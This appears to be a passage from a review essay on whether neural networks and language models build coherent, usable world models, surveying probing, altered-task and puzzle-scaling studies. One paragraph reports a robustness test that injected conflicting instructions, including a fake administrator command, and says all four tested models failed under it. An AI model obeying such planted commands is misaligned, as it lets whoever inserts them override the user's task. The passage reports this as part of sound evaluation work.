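Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles removal with a reasoning proxy. It attaches a tag to the removed object that makes the object less likely as an answer for any box, not just the box it came from. The model should therefore make mistakes when someone takes the jar out of one box and puts it in another. The researchers used this account to predict several kinds of failure, confirmed them in the model's answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

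Writing out its reasoning can change how a model handles state. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two Qwen models move files, some of which were locked. The models were occasionally told that a particular file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked, so they had to work this out from the history. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock. When it wrote out its reasoning before each command, about 2% did.

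Extra computing time doesn't explain the improvement, because filler text of the same length did not reproduce it. Giving the model an accurate table of the locks did not reproduce it either. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the model acted on the replacement even though its own history contradicted it. The content of the trace therefore guided the model's action, at least in this task.

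Without reasoning, the model could give an accurate answer about which files were locked and still issue an unsafe command. Mouseli and Moayedi found that its answer and its action depended on different parts of the prompt. Reading the right state out of a model, even by asking it directly, therefore does not guarantee that the model will use that state when it acts.

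## Are the internal models coherent and usable?

The studies of Othello and locked files looked at one piece of a domain at a time, such as the colour of a disc. A network can get many such facts right and still represent a set of facts that can't all be true together. It can also model a domain well for one task but fail to use that model for another. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly in small networks whose domains the researchers know completely.

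### Directions through Manhattan

In the taxi experiment from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues used records of New York taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections to produce millions of routes. Each training example gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes varied to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

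All the networks did very well on the usual tests. Given a new origin and destination, they produced a valid route at least 96% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Linear probes identified the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show why choosing legal moves proves little about a network's internal model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. Many intersections in Manhattan also allow the same turns, so a network can choose legal turns while confusing one intersection with another.

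Their own tests therefore look several turns ahead. Suppose a driver can reach a corner by going east and then north, or north and then east. The driver's options from that corner are the same either way. If the network allows "north, west" next only after the east-then-north route, it isn't treating both routes as ending at the same place. The researchers call treating them that way "compression".

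The companion test, "distinction", checks whether the network can tell two different corners apart. For example, both corners might allow a turn north, but only one might have a street leading west a block later. A network with the right map should allow "north, west" only from that corner.

The table gives the results of both tests and the share of routes that stayed valid when the researchers forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

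| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours | Valid, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 31% of routes failed. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, and a route with 40 turns has a 33% chance of at least one detour (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes it affected. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives no guarantee about such a network, which is competent only while it stays on a familiar kind of route.

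The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could, and invented one only when a route made no sense without it. The random-walk network's map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. About 20% of the routes behind this map were invalid, so the researchers also drew a map from correct routes after corrupting the same share of them at random. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors weren't just random mistakes.

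### How strict the tests are

Both tests count a network as allowing a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that this threshold is arbitrary. It particularly penalizes the network trained on shortest routes, which has good reason to give a legal turn in the wrong direction a probability below 1%. But the threshold doesn't easily explain the results of the random-walk network, which told different places apart almost perfectly and still failed the compression test half the time.

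In the compression test, a pair of routes also fails if there is a disagreement on even one of 30 sampled continuations. A network that mishandled 2.3% of continuations at random would score only 50% (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5). But random errors should make the score fall considerably as more continuations are sampled, and Vafa and colleagues found that the number of samples made little difference. The errors were therefore probably concentrated in particular pairs of routes.

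Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by playing chess against the network. They call a network sound if its top-ranked move is legal in every position that legal play can reach, so a single illegal move shows that it is unsound. Their most effective opponent picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of their 24 networks was sound. Against those trained on random games, this opponent forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games. In most of the networks, they also found that the board state a probe could read had no causal role in choosing the next move, unlike in Othello-GPT.

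### What the training data leave out

Training on varied routes made the taxi network far more robust, and Vafa and colleagues found the same with Othello. Othello-GPT scored 98% on compression when trained on random games and 0% when trained on championship games. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, 97% of games stayed legal for the network trained on random games, compared with 5% for the one trained on championship games. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain little information about what the rules allow.

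The amount of training data also matters. Balogh and Jelasity tested chess networks against an opponent that moved at random. A network trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 95% of games, compared with 67% for one trained on 10 million random games and 11% for one trained on 16 million human games. Random data are therefore not always best, although a network that plays well may also have fewer chances to make an illegal move because it beats a random opponent sooner.

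Other researchers have since trained new networks on the taxi routes. The original networks made only one pass through the data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that performance generally hadn't levelled off by that point, and its own networks made six passes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that training a network to predict several tokens ahead improves its compression score. Some of the incoherence therefore came from how the original networks were trained, so we can't treat their scores as a limit on what networks can learn from prediction.

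Vafa and colleagues also tried a version of their tests on eight general-purpose language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The statement "A is in seat 1" leaves two possible arrangements. Adding "B is next to C" rules out neither, so a coherent reasoner should accept exactly the same further statements with or without it. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements allowed only one arrangement, but it passed the compression test, which checks for this consistency, only 21% of the time.

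Each test used five further statements, and again one disagreement meant failure. If GPT-4's judgements were independent, a score of 21% would mean it was consistent about 73% of the time on a single statement (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21). That is still poor for such a small puzzle, especially as the models were allowed to reason in writing. But the models are from 2024 or earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar failures from GPT-4's time, when models asked to find routes and detours invented connections and got stuck in loops.

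### From orbits to forces

A network could pass every test of coherence on its original task and still be unable to use its model for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned Isaac Newton's laws. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be without those laws, because he had worked out that orbits are ellipses. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that had nothing to do with orbits.

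They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. It predicted the orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then tested it with what they call an inductive-bias probe, in which they retrained the network on very small datasets and examined how it extrapolated from them, instead of reading its activations as other probes do.

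In the cup example, the state is the ball's position, so the researchers would invent a label for each position, say 1 for cup A and 0 for B and C. They would fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences of swaps, then have it label many new ones. A network that relies on the ball's position should give the same label to all sequences that leave the ball under A, however different the swaps. When the test is repeated with many different invented labels, the network should also fairly often give different labels to sequences that end in different positions. The probe compares the network's labels with one another because a new sequence has no single right label if its final position never came up in the examples.

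For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invented 100 quantities that depended on the state and fine-tuned the network on 100 examples of each. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They also tried a quantity that physicists care about. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

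*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the correct forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger experiment, they had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

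Light and heavy planets follow practically the same orbits, so positions reveal almost nothing about a planet's mass. To keep this from making the task unfair, the researchers included two correct forces from every test orbit in the larger experiment's fine-tuning data. The masses are constant within an orbit, so the network only had to work out how force changes with distance. A very simple method that was given the true state recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were sufficient for a learner that already had the right variables.

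Networks trained on Othello also did poorly on the inductive-bias probe. They tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, which is all that matters for predicting a legal move. But their training still helped with another task. After fine-tuning to identify whether black or white had more discs, a transformer (the usual design for language models) was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% if it hadn't. A network can evidently reuse much of what it learned about the board even if it doesn't naturally generalise based on the board.

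The researchers ran a small test on three large reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions along an orbit and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining values without saying that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although the models had certainly read about Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but it suggests that knowing a law and recognising where it applies are separate abilities.

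### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues blame the orbit network's failure largely on its design in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The network began training with no information about which bins were close together, and even after 20 billion tokens it had learned only a blurred map of space. Without an accurate representation of distance, it could hardly compute forces.

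Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Their network then predicted orbits well, but what it represented depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian world model and the second a Newtonian one.

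The result for two positions makes sense from the physics. If *x* is a planet's position and Δ*t* a short interval, then approximately

*x*(next) = 2*x*(now) − *x*(previous) + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

The two positions supply everything needed to predict the next one except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only those positions has little choice but to compute it. With a long history, the network can fit an ellipse instead, and Liu and colleagues found that this predicts better. Training for prediction alone therefore favoured Kepler's ellipse over Newton's force, which is awkward for Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires understanding what produced the data.

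This reply explains much of the failure but doesn't reverse the result. The sun's gravitational pull was the same in all of Liu and colleagues' simulations, so their network had less to work out. They also used probes to show that the force was present in the network, but didn't test whether the network could apply it to a new task. Still, their experiment fits Mitchell's guess in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that people form abstract models because their memory and processing speed are limited, and that machines may need similar constraints.

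### Structures learned from a prompt

Large language models can pick up a pattern from the prompt, so they don't have to be retrained for every new domain. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models can then use such a pattern. They arranged unrelated words such as "city" and "wing" on a hidden grid and wrote out a long random walk, in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours on the grid. As four open models with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters read the walk, the arrangement of their internal representations of the words came to resemble the grid.

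The models could usually continue the walk with a legal next word. But they did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a separate reply, even though the grid was just as visible in their activations. The few formatting tokens between the message and the reply were enough to cause the drop.

In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk, then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it. The model had to apply the rule to another word. The best results were around 40%, on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some of the models exceeded 75%, so they could often learn the rule itself. The researchers also found that the words' representations lost some of the grid's structure when the words reappeared in the examples. They call such representations "inert" because the model has formed them but can't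 use them.

Reasoning models did better. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both. Several had some success when the words were arranged along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly once they had the coordinates, so the difficulty was in working out the grid or using it. It isn't clear how much of the advantage over the open models came from written reasoning, because without it Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes improved.

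In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) report more success with familiar structures. They gave 11 open models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, short statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol". Models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother, and did as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

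The researchers then took activations from a second prompt, which said that Daisy has a daughter Eve, who has a daughter Fiona. They replaced the activations at "Beth" in the first prompt with those at "Eve" and asked about Eve's family. The language model answered that Eve was Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. If the activations at "Eve" had stored the complete fact "daughter of Daisy", it should have named Daisy as her mother. It had stored the position in the family separately from the name, so it could put a new name in an old position. This is good evidence of a usable internal model, because the language model answered several different questions about the altered family correctly.

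The models mostly stored each relationship as a separate link and combined the links when a question required it. They didn't usually place everyone on one overall map, and nothing forced the links to agree. The researchers edited a few of the stored values and made a model output that Beth was Alice's daughter but that Beth's mother was Daisy. The unedited models had no such contradiction, which shows that a model can be coherent in practice without any mechanism that guarantees it.

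### Links that don't form a chain

Combining links seems to be harder when a model has learned them through training. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a 2026 ICLR paper, generates artificial worlds with known causal rules and fine-tunes language models on text describing events in them. The models can't have read about these worlds before fine-tuning, and the researchers control which parts the training covers.

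Suppose that in such a world a key opens a valve, an open valve fills a tank, and a full tank rings a bell. A question about association might be what one can infer about the valve from a ringing bell. A question about intervention might be what happens to the valve if someone rings the bell by hand, and the correct answer is that the valve stays as it was.

The study finds that models learn individual mechanisms, such as the effect of the valve on the tank, but struggle to combine them into causal chains they haven't seen. They also struggle with new kinds of scenario and with applying knowledge from one task to a related one. The study concludes that models learn local causal information but don't form an accurate causal model of the whole. Some failures do respond to training, as models could handle a changed mixture of events if the training data included a few examples of it.

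This could explain why models trained on enormous and varied text do well on so many benchmarks. Such text includes examples of most kinds of change that a test is likely to use, and a model may need only a few of each. If so, broader training would keep reducing visible failures without necessarily giving the model a general way to build chains. But models may treat small invented worlds learned through fine-tuning differently from the world they learned about in pretraining, so the result may not extend to their knowledge of ordinary causes.

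### People's maps are inconsistent too

People can also find their way with a mental map that couldn't match any physical space. *Metric information in cognitive maps* describes a virtual-reality maze with two hidden "wormholes" that moved people to another part of the maze and turned them 90 degrees. Only one of 50 participants reported noticing anything odd about the space. Muryy and Glennerster (2021), in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, found that people could usually choose the shortest route through such a maze, although an earlier study had found that people made gross errors when pointing to places in it.

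According to *Spatial memory distortions for the shapes of walked paths*, people's memories of familiar, real places sometimes violate the triangle inequality, the rule that going straight from one place to another can't be longer than going by way of a third. This suggests that people can have a world model of their own neighbourhood without having a coherent map of it.

This reply works well against the picture of Manhattan with its impossible flyovers, but less well against the detour results. The people in the mazes misjudged angles and distances but mostly knew which path led where. The compression and distinction tests measure only those connections, which the taxi networks got wrong. A person who takes a wrong turn can also look around and correct their map, whereas the taxi network had only its list of directions.

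Current language models can also look things up. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asks 82 questions about streets and places in West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. GPT-6 Luna got 3.1% right from memory and 99.3% right with mapping tools. The questions cover only one city and don't test whether the model's knowledge of it is coherent, but the second score shows that a system may have little need for an internal street map when it can use mapping tools.

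## Performance on altered versions of familiar tasks

Outside researchers usually can't examine the activations of the strongest commercial models, but they can change a problem that a model solves and test whether it solves the new version. The change should keep everything that a real solution needs and alter what a memorised pattern would rely on.

A simple addition problem illustrates the main kinds of change. The last column shows the answer a model might give if it follows an old pattern.

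| Version | Problem | Right answer | Answer from an old pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya picks 27 apples on Monday and 62 on Tuesday. How many does she pick? | 89 | 89 |
| New names and numbers | Omar picks 34 pears on Monday and 51 on Tuesday. How many does he pick? | 85 | 89 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, plus "Seven of Tuesday's apples are small." | 89 | 82 |
| Changed rule | The original, but Maya writes all her numbers in base nine. | 100 | 89 |

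The sum in the last row comes from *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025). Base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. Seven and two make nine, so the last digit is 0, with 1 carried. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so the answer is 100. A model that answers 89 has added in base ten and used the digit 9, which doesn't exist in base nine.

But the base-nine version is also harder, because the sum needs no carries in base ten and two in base nine. A model that can add in both bases could still make more mistakes in base nine.

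### Early results

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks with changed rules. For example, the models added numbers in unusual bases, judged chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places, and worked with "ThonPy", an invented version of Python that counts the items in a list from one instead of zero. Each task also came with a simpler question, such as which number comes next in base nine, to check that the model had understood the new rule.

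The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but often relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. People who cite the study as proof of mere recitation tend to leave out the finding of general skill.

These tasks also tell the model exactly what has changed. *Executable Counterfactuals* points out that answering a "what if" question can also require inferring something hidden. For example, if a shop takes an unstated discount off a bill, the solver has to work out the discount before calculating what the bill would have been with one more item. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a change and 68.6% when it also had to make this kind of inference.

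The best-known study of altered school mathematics is by Apple researchers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from a popular test called GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, and most did better on the original questions than was typical of their scores on the new versions. For GPT-4o the drop was negligible. Changing the numbers did more harm than changing the names. (Names matter much more in Mystery BlocksWorld, where they stand for the actions themselves.)

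In a further test, the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, even when the prompt included worked examples with similar distractions. The researchers suggested that the models were trying to replicate reasoning steps from their training data, where nearly every number in a question is needed for the answer.

The result for names and numbers has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the study with 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for the solution as Python code. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues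 had tried to match them, so some of the drop came from harder arithmetic.

A statistically insignificant drop may still be real, since 100 original questions are too few to reliably detect a difference of two or three points. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant sentences, which had produced by far the largest effect.

### Newer models

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 altered questions from the same 100 questions, with changes ranging from mild to severe. The study tested four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were no longer the latest. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and layout changes well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant context well, but GPT-4o-mini did not.

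All four models also failed under two other changes. One added instructions that conflicted with the task, ranging from a gentle hint at the wrong operation to a fake command from an administrator. A model that follows such a command may be too obedient, but its failure is little evidence about its arithmetic. The other change gave the question an impossible premise, and the models tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the problem. This second failure is better evidence for reasoning proxies, because the question still looks like a school exercise and the models answered it as one.

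*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered AIME problems in 13 ways, which Golsefid says included ciphers and reversed text. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some open models dropped to zero on particular changes. All the models did fairly well on simple word substitutions.

So a language model can avoid a large drop, but even one that is strong at mathematics can have one. Opus 4.6 lost so much accuracy that it must have been able to solve many of the original problems. It may struggle with decoding the scrambled text rather than with the mathematics that follows, and average accuracy can't separate the two.

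Models still have difficulty with open-ended questions about imagined worlds. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), models had to trace the consequences of a changed premise through several interacting causes. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine what follows. These scores rate free-form answers, so we can't compare them directly with accuracy on base-nine arithmetic.

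### Letter puzzles and the "mirage"

Nobody outside AI companies knows exactly what data a commercial model was trained on, so it is hard to tell how unfamiliar an altered task is. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training their own networks on letter puzzles.

The puzzles use two operations. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the network writes the intermediate word as its reasoning trace before giving the final word.

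The researchers varied the task, the length and the format. To vary the task, they trained networks on some pairs of operations and tested them on others. On familiar pairs, the networks got the whole chain right every time. In one test, networks trained on three of the four possible pairs had to do the fourth, moving the first letter twice. Their training had included that operation as both a first step and a second step, but only 0.01% of their chains were right. When the pair included an operation that was not in the training data, none of the chains were right.

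Suppose a network has never shifted the letters of a word by 13 places twice in a row. Asked to do so with APPLE, it should write NCCYR and then APPLE, since the second shift returns each letter to where it started. Instead, it follows the most similar pair of steps it knows. It correctly writes NCCYR, but then moves the first letter to the end and answers CCYRN. The researchers counted 100% of the reasoning traces in this test as correct, but only 0.01% of the answers.

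Networks also gave correct answers after writing incorrect intermediate steps. The two different operations give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. Networks that had learned one order and had to use the other wrote the wrong intermediate word every time but always gave the right answer.

Longer chains and small changes of format, such as a meaningless extra token, also caused many more mistakes. Zhao and colleagues concluded that reasoning in traces is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data. They found that examples of the new kind, making up only about 0.015% of the data, could quickly repair a failure. A critic would call this just more pattern learning, but it also suggests that the networks were not far from the right procedure.

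They support their conclusion with a theorem that limits the error on new data:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√[ln(1/δ) / 2*n*].

Here *B* is the largest possible error, Δ measures how much the test data differ from the training data on a scale from 0 to 1, *n* is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. Once Δ passes one half, the middle term alone exceeds *B*, so the bound allows every outcome from perfect accuracy to total failure. Evidence that a network will fail on unfamiliar data therefore has to come from the experiments.

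The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, doesn't think the experiments support such a broad conclusion either. He argues that a network of about 600,000 parameters is far too small to stand in for a reasoning model. He also considers shifting letters to be computation, not reasoning, because the network never has to choose between approaches or backtrack after a mistake. He adds that the researchers never tested people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own fields.

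The current version of the paper partly answers the objection about size. It reports consistent results for networks of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion. But there is another reason to doubt that the result carries over to commercial models. With only three pairs to learn, a network can easily memorise three whole procedures and gains little by separating each into steps. The networks that Nadgir and colleagues trained faced an enormous number of combinations, and they did learn the steps and recombine them. Failure on letter puzzles may therefore be due more to the lack of variety in the training data than to learning from traces itself, and commercial models are trained on much more varied data.

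Goedecke's demand for a human comparison is harder to meet. A person who knew the two operations could easily shift the alphabet twice, but they would have learned what "shift" means long before the experiment, while these networks were trained only on the puzzles.

### Puzzles that grow

Another way to alter a familiar task is to keep its rules and make it bigger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another Apple study, did this with four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other puzzles were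 Checker Jumping, in which two groups of checkers change places, and Blocks World.

The researchers compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with versions that didn't write long reasoning traces. On small puzzles, the versions without long traces did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they were well below their length limit. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

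Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If they are right, the models' success depended more on how familiar a puzzle was than on how many steps it took.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to flaws in the experiment. It made three main objections. First, long solutions come close to the models' output limits. Second, models sometimes stop early on purpose, and one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Third, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the researchers had marked models as failing on unsolvable puzzles.

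The last objection was correct, and the revised Apple paper drops those puzzles. It notes that models mostly failed with three or more pairs anyway.

The output limit explains much less. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but the models failed at around eight. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten.

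An early mistake rules out a shortage of space, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the method. Suppose it has the method and gets each move right 99% of the time. It would then solve the puzzle with five disks in 73% of attempts (0.99³¹), with eight disks in about 8%, and with ten disks almost never. Its first mistake would come at about move 100 on average. A small, steady rate of slips can therefore look like a sudden collapse. When the researchers removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, the collapse remained, which excludes one source of slips but leaves others.

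Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. This shows that the models could state the method, but the program is a textbook exercise, so they may have recalled it. Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would hide whether a model could carry out the steps itself, which is what they wanted to measure.

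In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) settled part of the argument by rerunning two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the model never had to write a long answer and had no reason to cut one short. It still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks, often moving disks back and forth without end.

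The results for River Crossing were very different. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for their smallest puzzles. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat.

The solution for 100 pairs is long but repetitive. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. Gemini could therefore produce nearly 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern was simple, but it failed at a 255-move Tower of Hanoi even in small portions, so length alone can't explain the failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, each move depends on the positions of the disks, so the model has to track them accurately. On this evidence, Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues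 were right that the models' failures in the Tower of Hanoi weren't only due to output length.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on nine kinds of puzzle. The later models, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, solved much larger puzzles than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they also failed once the puzzles became large enough. Models got furthest with the Tower of Hanoi and failed sooner at Checker Jumping and the Rubik's Cube.

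*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found the same with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on a reasoning problem whose depth the researchers could increase. At a depth of 15, Sol was right in all ten attempts and Opus in six of ten. At 127, each was right in three of 100 attempts, and at 255 the two together were right in one of 200. When the researchers let the models use code, accuracy rose from 1% to 88%. The models could evidently work out a procedure that they couldn't reliably carry out in their own text.

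### Programming in little-used languages

A programming problem keeps its logic when the language changes. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or checking whether brackets match, and asked models to solve them in languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays.

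The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the unusual languages, no model scored above 11.2%, even with the documentation in the prompt and, in some tests, several rounds of feedback from running the code. In March, the project's web page, *EsoLang-Bench*, reported that coding agents did about twice as well as prompted models but reached only 13.8% on Brainfuck.

That result didn't last long. In June 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra) tested models in a full harness, the software that lets a model edit files and run programs. The agents could test their code any number of times and had three chances to submit each solution. The table compares GPT-5.4's results with its best score from the earlier prompting methods.

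| Language | Public projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.4, with a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

(Python has 684,596.) Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% across the four languages, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. These models score within seven points of one another on a standard test of ordinary software work.

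The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. In one case, Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose output was 13 times as long and passed every test. In a generator, the agent can name memory cells and reuse working code, so it doesn't have to remember what each cell holds.

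When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those written in Python. Telling weaker agents about the strategy hardly helped. A small library of working Python parts, which contained no solved problems, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 solved problems to 64, but Haiku only from four to seven.

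The agents turned an unfamiliar task back into a familiar one, as a good human programmer probably would, and a defender of the imitation account could point to this. But to write a correct Brainfuck generator in Python, an agent still has to know what each Brainfuck command does to the memory, and when the output fails, it has to find out why. Sharma and colleagues describe this as building a working model of the language. Some of that model is in the files and some in the network, and the experiment doesn't show how much is in each.

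The original 11% is also weaker evidence against the models than it seemed. A programmer who had just read the Brainfuck manual would probably also fail to write a sorting program if they had little or no chance to run it.

A model that doesn't know a programming language can also appear to reason poorly. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a rarely used language for symbolic algebra. On one set of 100 tasks, no model, not even one with 756 billion parameters, wrote a valid program without the documentation. Nobody can deduce a language's punctuation from first principles, so this result mostly measures what the models had read. On 32 more self-contained problems, GLM-5.3 still completed 46.9%. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on FORM beat much larger models on some of the tests, even when the larger models had the documentation.

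### Why the tests need people

Accuracy may fall on an altered task because the model has lost a pattern it relied on, because the new version is harder, as with the two extra carries in base nine, or because the model misread the new rule. Wu and colleagues' simple check tests for misreading. To measure how much harder the new version is, researchers need solvers who understand the task, and people are the obvious choice.

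The study of altered riddles by Fascendini and colleagues shows how much a human comparison group can matter. People found the altered riddles much easier than the originals, so it is unlikely that the models scored lower because the new versions were confusing.

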